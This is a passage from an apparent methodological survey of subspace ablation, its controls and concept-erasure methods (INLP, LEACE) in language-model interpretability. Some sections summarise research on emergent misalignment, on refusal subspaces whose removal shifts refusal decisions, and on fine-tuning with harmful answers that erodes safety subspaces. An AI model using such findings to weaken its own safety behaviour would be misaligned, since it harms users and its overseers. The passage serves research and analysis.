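The helix ablation may have the same problem. PCA normally subtracts the average state before finding directions of variation, so fitting a helix to the principal components does not measure how much of the average state lies in the same subspace. Zero ablation would delete that part too. Mean ablation would keep it and still remove the helix, because all 100 numbers would share the same point in the subspace. But it would also remove the number's parity, units digit and size, so it solves only the problem of constant offsets.

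### When a feature can be split

If a subspace may hold several things at once, a test of whether its contents can be separated would be useful. Engels and colleagues propose one. They define a feature as a function f from some set of inputs to a vector with one or more dimensions. A feature is *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups, x and y, in either of two ways:

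- It is *separable* if x and y are statistically independent, so that p(x, y) = p(x)p(y).
- It is a *mixture* if its distribution is the sum of two distributions that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because y is zero throughout it.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of places, which often occur together but they treat as independent. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, with a separate direction for each breed, since only one applies at a time. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible, and they regard it as truly multidimensional.

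Real states rarely satisfy these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices that measure how nearly they do. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between x and y that any rotation can produce:

S(f) = min I(x; y)

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. A low index therefore means that the feature is nearly separable. The ε-mixture index is

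M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. It finds the thin slab of space that contains the largest share of the points, so a high index means that many of them lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

They computed both indices for two-dimensional projections of the states. For separability, they tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. For the mixture index, they searched for the best slab by gradient descent, with ε set to 0.1 for the weekday circle. They then ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder features by how irreducible they appeared. The circles for weekdays, months and years, which they had already identified by hand, all ranked in the top 28.

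The indices depend only on how the states are distributed, so two models with the same states but different later layers would get the same scores. The indices can therefore help find interesting structures, but they cannot show whether a model uses them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based".

The helix's period-2 term and period-5 circle illustrate the difference. Among the numbers 0 to 99, every combination of parity and remainder after division by 5 occurs ten times, so the two parts are independent and the feature they form is perfectly separable. Yet together they determine the units digit. If the remainder is 3, for example, an odd number ends in 3 and an even number ends in 8. A later layer could combine the two parts and use the result as a single variable.

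Statistical dependence does not show that a model uses two parts together either. A number's position on the period-10 circle determines its parity, so the circle and the period-2 term are dependent, but one neuron could read the parity while another reads the circle. Dependence also varies with the dataset. If every number ended in a digit from 0 to 4, each remainder after division by 5 would occur with only one parity, so the period-2 term and the period-5 circle would become dependent without any change to the model.

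Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on computation. To apply it, a researcher finds a subspace for which patching always produces the output of the source prompt, then tests whether the subspace can be split without changing the result. This comes closer to testing what the model uses. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without specifying a task.

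### Nearly orthogonal features

One could object that features in a large model barely overlap, so deleting one does almost nothing to the others. This objection has some force for random directions. Two random directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in absolute value. Deleting an eight-dimensional subspace removes on average only 8/4,096, or 0.2 percent, of a random direction's squared length.

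The objection seems largely right for features unrelated to numbers. The helix ablation did about as much damage as removing the entire state, and small losses from many unrelated features are unlikely to explain that. But parity, the approximate units digit and the approximate size of the number are weighted sums of the helix's functions. Their directions lie inside the deleted subspace, so the ablation removes them too, however nearly orthogonal other features are to that subspace.

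Related features may not have random directions. Engels and colleagues find circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, because they expect several such features to describe one multidimensional object. Small overlaps can also add up when a feature has several dimensions. They prove that if individual directions have cosines of at most δ with one another, subspaces built from d of them can overlap by up to δd/(1 − δd). For δ = 1/64 and d = 8, this worst-case overlap is about 0.14, or nine times the maximum overlap between individual directions.

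The size of a feature matters as well as its angle. In LLaMA2-7B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, the largest massive activation alone would typically contribute about 2,557/64, or 40, to the coordinate along a random direction. That is 200 times the median magnitude of an entry in the stream. Deleting the direction at the token where this activation occurs would remove only a tiny fraction of the activation, but the change could be large compared with ordinary features.

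Even if features have separate directions at one layer, later layers may not keep their effects separate. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers on the internal states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and correlational measures suggested that most features responded to only one concept. But when they changed the strength of the best feature for each concept, several concepts often changed at once, although the features barely interacted with one another. They conclude that even when two features operate in separate spaces, each may still affect more than one concept.

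## Controls for subspace ablation in published work

Researchers usually pair a subspace ablation with a control measurement to rule out a less interesting explanation for the damage. The model might break after losing any few dimensions, or the chosen dimensions might hold an unusually large part of the state. The deletion might harm everything the model does. Or the method that found the subspace might find one in any network, even an untrained one. Each explanation has its own control, and passing one control does not rule out the other explanations.

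### Random subspaces of equal rank

The usual control deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the concept's subspace. If this does no harm, the damage from deleting the concept's subspace must depend on which dimensions the researcher deleted, not just how many.

A random subspace is a weak control because it holds very little of a state's squared length. On average, k random dimensions of a d-dimensional residual stream hold only k/d of it, or 0.22 percent for nine of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions.

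Subspaces that researchers find by studying the states tend to hold much more of the variance than random subspaces do. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured this for single directions trained to predict a score from five sets of representations. The trained directions held between 1.63 and 4.82 percent of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.05 and 0.26 percent. Deleting a trained direction therefore differs from deleting a random one in both the direction removed and the amount of variance removed.

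*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines how fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed a "persona" subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the share of such answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of equal rank had no effect. But a random subspace of rank k captures only about k/d of the squared length of a d-dimensional activation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace that the model uses. This is a real concern here because removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

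A subspace can also matter for one behaviour without being specific to it. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) found two-dimensional subspaces for several kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful requests and refusing to breach copyright. Removing the subspace for one kind reliably shifted the model's decisions about that kind, but often shifted decisions about other kinds by about as much.

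A random control is stricter when its features are about as active as the ones being tested. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested 26 sparse autoencoder features that it associated with a model correcting itself. For comparison, it drew three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly, and it used the same prompts and random seeds throughout. Deleting the self-correction features greatly reduced self-correction, while deleting the matched features did not, although both deletions had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempt. This is much better evidence that the model uses the chosen features (claim 2) than a comparison with random dimensions.

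### Principal components and the H-Probes study

A stricter control deletes the top principal components of the states, which hold at least as much variance as any other subspace of the same rank. If deleting the chosen subspace still does more damage, the amount of variance removed cannot be the reason.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, made this comparison for models finding paths through small binary trees. The prompt showed a tree with shuffled labels, and the model had to list the nodes on the shortest path between two or three of them. The researchers trained a linear map to five dimensions, in which straight-line distances matched distances in the tree, and one direction that predicted a node's depth. They zero-ablated the six dimensions spanned by the map and the direction at layer 31 of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, then had it answer again.

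Deleting the subspace chosen for its tree structure reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the top six components of the states during the model's written reasoning, and somewhat less than deleting the top six components at the node tokens. Deleting a subspace chosen without reference to trees was therefore at least as damaging. Deleting the entire state reduced accuracy to zero.

The control subspace may overlap with the probe subspace. Dawes and colleagues reduced the states to ten principal components before training their probes, so the six probe dimensions lie within those ten. If the six node-token components used for the control came from the same analysis, they lie within those ten as well. Two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 dimensions, so the control would also remove part of the probe subspace.

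The experiment supports the claims that the subspace carries information about the tree, since the probes also worked on held-out problems, and that the model uses something in the subspace. It does not show that the model uses the tree structure (claim 3). Dawes and colleagues accept that such effects "can reflect correlated representational structure". Their other results also show a difference between the information a subspace carries and what the model uses. When they kept 50 principal components instead of ten, the probes became more accurate, but ablating the resulting subspace changed the model's output much less.

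There is a further problem in how they scored the damage. They ran the tree ablations only on problems that the model had originally solved, where any disturbance can only lower accuracy. On HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning, they also ablated the model on problems it had failed. Their percentages for 82 questions about common ancestors correspond to these counts of correct answers:

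| Questions | No ablation | Probe subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 originally right | 33 | 17 | 24 |
| 49 originally wrong | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| All 82 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

Removing the probe subspace changed many answers but did not lower the score over all 82 questions, because it corrected exactly as many answers as it made wrong. The probe subspace looks far more important than the random one when only the originally correct answers are counted.

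Removing even a random subspace can look harmful when researchers test a model only on questions it had already solved. On grade-school mathematics problems selected this way, removing a random subspace lowered the reasoning model's score by 2.75 points and the score of a chat model of the same size by 6.23 points. Removing the distance subspace lowered their scores by 5.49 and 33.77 points, so only the chat model shows a large difference between the two removals.

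### Other tokens and the line-breaking study

A researcher can also check whether an ablation harms predictions that should not depend on the concept. Gurnee and colleagues did this in their study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They zero-ablated the leading dimensions of the character count and ablated a random subspace of equal rank as a baseline. They then measured the loss separately for newlines and for all other tokens. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct next token. Ablating the count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

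This control rules out general damage, which the random baseline cannot do. If the deletion had damaged the model's grammar or vocabulary, the loss on ordinary words would have risen too. But an average over all the other tokens can hide harm to a few of them. If the log-probability of one in a hundred fell by one unit, the average would change by only 0.01.

A control can also miss uses of the subspace that its test text does not contain. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same geometry in three attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence remains when the prompt fixes its length. It also reports signs of the same mechanism in DNA sequences, ASCII tables and tweets quoted in news articles. If Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its character count as widely, deleting the count subspace would damage those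 tasks too, and a test on line-wrapped prose would not detect the damage.

The pattern of damage also does not identify which variable the model lost. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the ablation on a two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters *remaining* in the line, and again found a large effect only before newlines. Characters used and characters remaining are different quantities, but the model needs both for the same decision.

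Gurnee and colleagues exempt the count subspace from their own warning about dedicated subspaces because nearly every token has a count. Line width, the number of characters that a full line holds, can be used to test that reasoning. They trained linear probes for each possible width and each possible count, and the directions for a width and a count of the same value had a cosine of about 0.25. Deleting a count direction would therefore remove about 6 percent (0.25²) of the squared length of the matching width direction, and deleting the whole count subspace could remove more. Dense activity evidently did not keep the width and count directions orthogonal. The model also uses width only to break lines, so any damage from losing part of it would show up in the same place as damage from losing the count.

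Gurnee and colleagues therefore did well to add an intervention that changes the count without deleting the subspace. Their prompt had lines of at most 50 characters and had reached 42. The natural next word, "aluminum." with its space and full stop, needs ten more, so the model should break the line. They replaced the average state for the true count with the average for another count c:

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

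The experiment changed the model's states only within the six-dimensional count subspace, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. The two counts were kept six characters apart to match the text. If the model uses the count, it should write the word rather than break the line when the count c is low enough for the word to fit. Changing the states in this subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

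The intervention subtracts one average and adds another, so it doesn't change constant offsets or features unrelated to the count. It is therefore stronger evidence than the ablation that the model uses the count. But the inserted averages include everything that varies with the count, and any arrangement of 150 distinguishable points could pass the same test. The ablation and the intervention together support claim 2, but neither shows that the curve matters (claim 3).

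### The same ablation in Llama

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. In the model's fifth layer, the average states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a helix-like curve, and three principal components account for 96.8 percent of the variance among them. Deleting these three dimensions raised the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random dimensions had no effect. Mean ablation gave very similar results to zero ablation, so the loss of a constant offset cannot explain the increase in error.

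A second ablation makes the result harder to attribute to a helix. Todd and colleagues trained three linear probes to read the coordinates of an ideal helix, which are a sine and a cosine with a period of 155 characters and the count itself. Deleting the three probe directions had little effect at line widths up to 150, although the error grew for wider lines. So two three-dimensional subspaces are each associated with a helix, but only one of them is needed within the normal range.

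Ablating the probe's directions was probably harmless because they need not be the directions along which the states move as the count changes. Regression chooses directions that predict the count well despite other variation, and deleting them can leave much of the information about the count elsewhere in the state. Llama could therefore still use the helix. However, the ablation does show that finding a helix with probes and damaging the model by deleting principal components are separate results, which together are not evidence for claim 3.

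Todd and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to move its states closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks directly. This cut its average error over all widths from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. When they copied only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell no further than 12.9, so most of the benefit depended on changes outside those dimensions. The helical shape mattered only modestly, since training the model to space the counts evenly along a straight line still cut the error to 8.4. Imposing an ideal helix on a random three-dimensional subspace cut it to 10.6.

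### Null models

All these controls compare subspaces of one trained network. A null-model control instead repeats the entire analysis on a network that should not contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that a simple classifier, or probe, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the states of a language model with random weights. Information about the input survives random processing, so a probe's success may not reflect anything the network learned.

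Full randomisation is a useful check on claim 1 but a poor control for ablation. A network with random weights cannot do addition or line breaking, so ablation cannot make it worse at either task. *Dead Salmons* also proposes partial nulls, such as resetting one block of layers, rotating the representation at random, or using a checkpoint from early in training. Some of these networks may perform well enough for ablation to have a measurable effect. But the paper calls correcting such false positives "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all beat a random baseline.

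Another control keeps the trained network but shuffles the labels. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* compared a direction fitted to the real labels with one fitted to permuted labels. Deleting the first direction caused the performance of a probe for the score to collapse, while deleting the second barely affected it. This result supports only claim 1 because it measures what a probe can read, but the design would work equally well for measuring the model's own performance.

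Ablating the span of a helix fitted to shuffled numbers would suit the helix experiment, where Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their ablation with removing the whole layer. They had already used such fits as a control for patching. The columns of a shuffled fit are weighted sums of the same 100 number states, so deleting their span would remove directions that those states occupy, whereas nine random dimensions would barely overlap with those directions.

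### Ablation with isolation and transfer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used random controls throughout, across four different interventions. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, Llama-3.1 70B saw some examples, then read a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had to produce the word. With 24 examples, it was correct about 88 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues looked for a subspace in which the arrangement of concepts stays nearly the same from the middle layers onwards.

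Xu and colleagues patched the subspace from a normal prompt into one that asked the model to identify a corrupted description. At the best layer, this recovered 98 percent of the lost log-probability of the correct word, far more than patching a random subspace did. Ablating the subspace also did more harm than ablating a random one. At the worst layers, the log-probability fell by more than 1, which leaves the correct word with less than about 37 percent of its former probability. Because performance did not collapse, they infer that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer.

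Isolation reverses the ablation, keeping the projection and deleting the remainder:

h → UUᵀh

Performance stayed close to normal at most layers and declined only near the end of the network. This experiment comes closer than ordinary patching to testing the strong form of sufficiency, although later layers could still collect information from the other tokens.

The transfer experiment comes closest to testing a structure. Xu and colleagues took the difference between the states for two concepts, a and b, after one set of examples, and added it to the state for b after a different set:

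h_b′ + U′QUᵀ(h_a − h_b)

The primes mark the second set of examples, and U and U′ are bases for the subspace in each setting. Q is a matrix that can rotate or reflect the difference but not stretch it. Q was fitted on some concepts and tested on others. The transfer shifted the model's preference from b towards a almost as strongly as a patch within a single setting, and much more strongly than a transfer through random subspaces.

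If the model arranged the concepts arbitrarily in each setting, a rotation fitted to some of them would not work for the rest. The transfer is therefore evidence that the concepts' relative positions are similar across settings and that the model's answer depends on those positions. This supports claim 2 and part of claim 3, but it does not establish a particular shape, such as a circle or a tree, and it provides little evidence about how later layers use the positions (claim 4).

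Xu and colleagues call the result a "dedicated conceptual subspace", but none of the four interventions tests whether it holds anything besides concepts. Isolation gives some reason to think it does. If later layers can work almost normally with only this part of the state, it probably also carries other information they need from that token, such as the fact that the answer should be a single word.

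## Complete and selective removal of a concept

If a subspace carries more than its target concept, deleting it damages other properties too, so the deletion has poor selectivity. The subspace that Xu and colleagues isolated probably has this problem. A deletion is also incomplete if part of the concept lies outside the deleted subspace and the model can still read it there.

Incomplete or unselective removal can cause a drop in performance or hide one. Suppose a researcher deletes a subspace that encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then tests whether the model still chooses the right verb form.

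| Failure | What happens in the model | Score | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor selectivity | The model does not use the subject's number, but it needs something else in the subspace | Falls | The model uses the subject's number |
| Poor selectivity | The model uses the number, but the deletion also removes something that caused errors | Stays level or rises | The model does not use the number |
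| Poor completeness | The model uses the number and reads it from another part of the state | Stays level | The model does not use the number |
| Poor completeness | Later layers read only the deleted copy, although another copy remains | Falls | The subspace held all the information about the number |

In the last case, the researcher's only mistake would be about where the state holds the subject's number, since the model does use it. Deleting a random subspace of equal rank would not distinguish any of these cases from a clean removal.

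### From nullspace projection to LEACE

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a way to remove a concept one classifier at a time. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the model's states, then deletes the directions that the classifier uses. A new classifier can often still beat chance, because several directions may each carry part of the information, so the researcher repeats the process until new classifiers no longer beat chance. Each round is certain to disable the classifier it targets, but there is no guarantee of how many rounds will be needed or what else they will remove.

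INLP was originally meant to prevent classifiers from using protected attributes, such as gender. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used it to test whether a model relies on a property. The test removes a property, such as part of speech, from the states of BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words, and measures how BERT's predictions change. The results confirmed that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can read accurately.

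LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated classifiers with a single formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives it as

h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2}(h − μ)

where μ is the average state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudo-inverse of its square root. The formula first rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and the last step reverses the rescaling and subtracts the result. If the researcher knows the concept's value z for every state, *LEACE* (2023) offers a more precise version, which subtracts only what a linear regression on z predicts about the state.

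LEACE guarantees *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Among linear maps with a constant offset that achieve this, LEACE changes the states least, measured by average squared distance. For a concept with separate classes, guardedness means that every class has the same average state.

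A concept can still be readable when its classes have equal averages. Suppose every singular subject has the value 0 along some direction, while two thirds of plural subjects have the value −1 and the other third have the value 2. Both averages are 0, so the direction satisfies the guarantee. Yet two neurons, one that activates below 0 and one that activates above it, would identify every plural. Even a linear score keeps some ranking information, since it places a plural below a singular two times in three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes guardedness over a whole dataset from guardedness within each part of it. The singular and plural averages might be equal over all sentences but differ among questions.

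The main concern with the helix ablation is its selectivity, which linear guardedness does not guarantee. Surviving copies of the number are a smaller concern, because the ablation already comes close to linear guardedness for the helix's functions, and deleting the entire state did little further damage.

### When two concepts share a direction

Complete removal of one concept can make selective removal impossible. Let u and v be the unit directions of two concepts, with cosine ρ. Deleting v at a right angle leaves u with a squared length of 1 − ρ². An oblique projection, which removes v at a slant, can delete v and leave u exactly as it was, but Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that it must then stretch some states by a factor of at least

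1/√(1 − ρ²)

This factor is about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. If u and v lie on the same line, no linear map can remove one and preserve the other.

Samanta and colleagues tested this extreme case in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Before any intervention, B could be detected from the network's output with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LEACE reduced this to 0.502, as intended, but more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only the output weights to suppress B made B equally hard to detect and left A's error unchanged.

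That second method left B in the internal state, which the experiment held fixed. When Samanta and colleagues restored a single output constant to its earlier value in a larger set of 100 such models, the detection score for B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. Failure to detect a concept in a model's output is therefore poor evidence that the concept has been completely removed.

### Amnesic probing with three methods

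*Amnesic Probing* included two controls for its removals. One deletes an equal number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back to the model, which should restore its performance if it lost only the target property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applied both controls to INLP, LEACE and mean projection. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction between that class's average state and the average of the remaining classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

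Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed three grammatical properties from BERT, whose word-prediction accuracy was originally 94.1 percent. The table gives the accuracy after each removal, then after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
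| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

All three methods reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to roughly that of always guessing the most common class. INLP did far more damage because it was far less selective. To remove grammatical relations, INLP applied 779 projections, while the other two methods applied 41 each. The standard base version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions would delete nearly the whole state, and the random control therefore can't be used to tell whether the relations mattered.

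Restoring the correct labels for grammatical relations brought accuracy to 87.1 percent after INLP, 96.8 percent after mean projection and 96.6 percent after LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as evidence that mean projection and LEACE removed mainly the target concept. This is reasonable evidence, but accuracy with both methods exceeded the original 94.1 percent, so the labels evidently did more than replace what the model had lost.

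Even the two more selective methods give different estimates of how much the property matters. Mean projection and LEACE each removed 41 directions for grammatical relations and left probe accuracy at 14.3 percent, but one lowered word prediction by 14.6 points and the other by 7.3. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how heavily a model relies on a concept, even when the removal passes both controls.

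### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defined a score for each of the two requirements. They trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, on unmodified states and used them to predict the target property and other properties after an intervention. They measured distance with δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities.

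For an intervention that removes a property with k possible values, completeness is

c = 1 − (k/(k − 1))·δ(P̂, U)

where P̂ is the probe's list of probabilities after the intervention and U gives every value the same probability. For a counterfactual intervention, which replaces the property's value with another, it is

c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P* gives the new value a probability of 1. Selectivity compares the probabilities for some other property before the intervention, Q, with those after it, Q̂:

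s = 1 − δ(Q̂, Q)/m, with m = max(1 − min Q, max Q)

Dividing by m, the largest change possible, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Averaging over the test examples gives C and S, and their harmonic mean is the reliability:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

For example, suppose the probe still gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for singular and plural after a removal. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities for another noun's number move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is about 0.53. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't get a good score from perfect selectivity alone.

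Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy". The target was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". These are the scores in the final layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
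|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each state to the opposite side of their boundaries. The three nonlinear methods change the state until a small neural network predicts the new value. RLACE searches for a low-rank subspace whose removal prevents linear classifiers from predicting the concept. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

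INLP and AlterRep share their classifiers, so the classifiers cannot explain the gap between 0.33 and 1.00 in completeness. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has a grammatical number. A state with number removed resembles nothing in the probe's training data, whereas a state changed from singular to plural resembles the state for a real sentence. For a related reason, *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE only to the symptoms of a disease, which can be absent, and treats erasure as ill-defined for changes between two real values, such as two genders or occupations.

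The completeness formula may also score successful removal too low. If 70 percent of the training examples were singular, a probe with no information should return 0.7 for singular and 0.3 for plural, and the formula would score perfect removal at only 0.6. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the overall label frequencies are a better target when the aim is to erase a concept rather than to test a model's use of it. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, so they cannot detect harm to anything else.

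*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the same measures for counterfactual interventions in newer models. On a similar agreement task, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.49 in the much smaller Pythia-70M, where its selectivity fell to 0.32. The paper's own method scored 0.87 and 0.89. However, it directly raises the desired verb's score and lowers the original verb's, so a changed verb is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number.

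### Removing language from multilingual models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, November 2026) shows how far a removal can be from complete even when an existing probe fails. It examines an earlier proposal that weakening the language-related part of a model's middle layers improves its reasoning in many languages. The study used four models of seven to nine billion parameters.

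To find the language subspace, they collected states for 7,500 mathematics problems, each in the same eleven languages. One method averaged the states for each language and found the directions that separate these averages. With eleven averages, it can find at most ten. A second method took each problem's states, subtracted their average across the translations, and applied PCA to the differences. This kept the mathematical content constant while the language changed.

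On a separate set of problems, each subspace captured less than half of the difference between two translations at the middle layers where they did worst. The first method's ten dimensions held 24.0 to 44.8 percent of the difference's squared length, and the second method's ten held 29.6 to 46.2 percent.

Punglia and colleagues then deleted each subspace and tried to identify the language with two linear probes, a *frozen* probe trained on the original states and a *retrained* probe trained on the states after deletion. Accuracy was perfect before deletion. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy after deleting ten dimensions at one middle layer of each model.

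| Model | Language averages | PCA without language labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

The retrained probe stayed above 99.7 percent in every test, across layers, methods and numbers of deleted dimensions. Most of the damage to the frozen probe in the first three models therefore affected only one way of reading the language. Deleting directions chosen without language labels did about as much damage, so the effect was not specific to the language subspace either.

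A later layer resembles the frozen probe in that training fixed its weights before the deletion. That layer might therefore be unable to read information about the language that survives in the state, which is the last case in the first table. But a layer may also read directions that neither probe uses. Punglia and colleagues measured each layer separately, without running the edited states through the rest of the model, so these tests cannot show whether the model uses the surviving information.

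They examined behaviour in a separate experiment on Qwen2.5, with 250 school mathematics problems in each language. The interventions weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper layers, while the model read the prompt. The standard version subtracted 30 percent of the component and later added 30 percent. Such a partial subtraction is reversible, so it changes the strength of the component without removing any information. Of 37 variants, these gave the highest accuracy and the highest share of answers that were both correct and in the right language:

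| Intervention | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten dimensions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One dimension | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-dimensional intervention improved the model's accuracy in mathematics, but nearly a fifth of the answers were no longer in the requested language. The one-dimensional version did slightly better when answers had to be both correct and in the requested language. However, Punglia and colleagues selected and tested it on the same problems, so its gain of 1.60 points needs confirmation on new ones.

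The intervention may have raised accuracy by moving the model towards a language in which it is better at mathematics, so the gain does not show that language-related activity interfered with reasoning. Punglia and colleagues obtained similar gains without changing the internal states. They left the problem in its original language and changed the worked examples and answer cue to English or Chinese. On problems in nine other languages, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 with Chinese, while the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 64.71 and 95.45 points respectively.

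GLM-Z1 solved mathematics problems more accurately when it received English examples and an explicit instruction to answer in the problem's language than when the entire prompt was in that language (74.62 percent versus 70.76 percent). It also answered in the right language more often (97.02 percent versus 94.53 percent).

### Directions tied to safe behaviour

With safety training, the problem is selectivity. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that subspaces tied to safe behaviour also carry general ability in five Llama and Qwen models. Most of their tests concern changes to a model's weights rather than its states, but the projections work the same way. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, and treated the leading directions of that difference as the candidate safety subspace.

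They then fine-tuned the safe models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics problems and 20 percent harmful answers. Deleting the part of the new weight change that lay within the subspace reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen more. For a similar reduction in harmfulness, deleting this part also reduced mathematical ability more than deleting random directions did.

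Keeping only the part of the weight change inside the subspace also affected both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping the leading half of the directions gave 55 percent accuracy on mathematics and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping an equally large random subspace gave 52 percent and 1.68. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the leading directions strongly affects behaviour, whether useful or harmful.

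Their evidence about internal states is weaker. They compared the directions along which states varied most for mathematics prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This rules out an obvious division among the largest directions, but the comparison could miss a smaller direction specific to safety.

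### A subspace trained to hold hue

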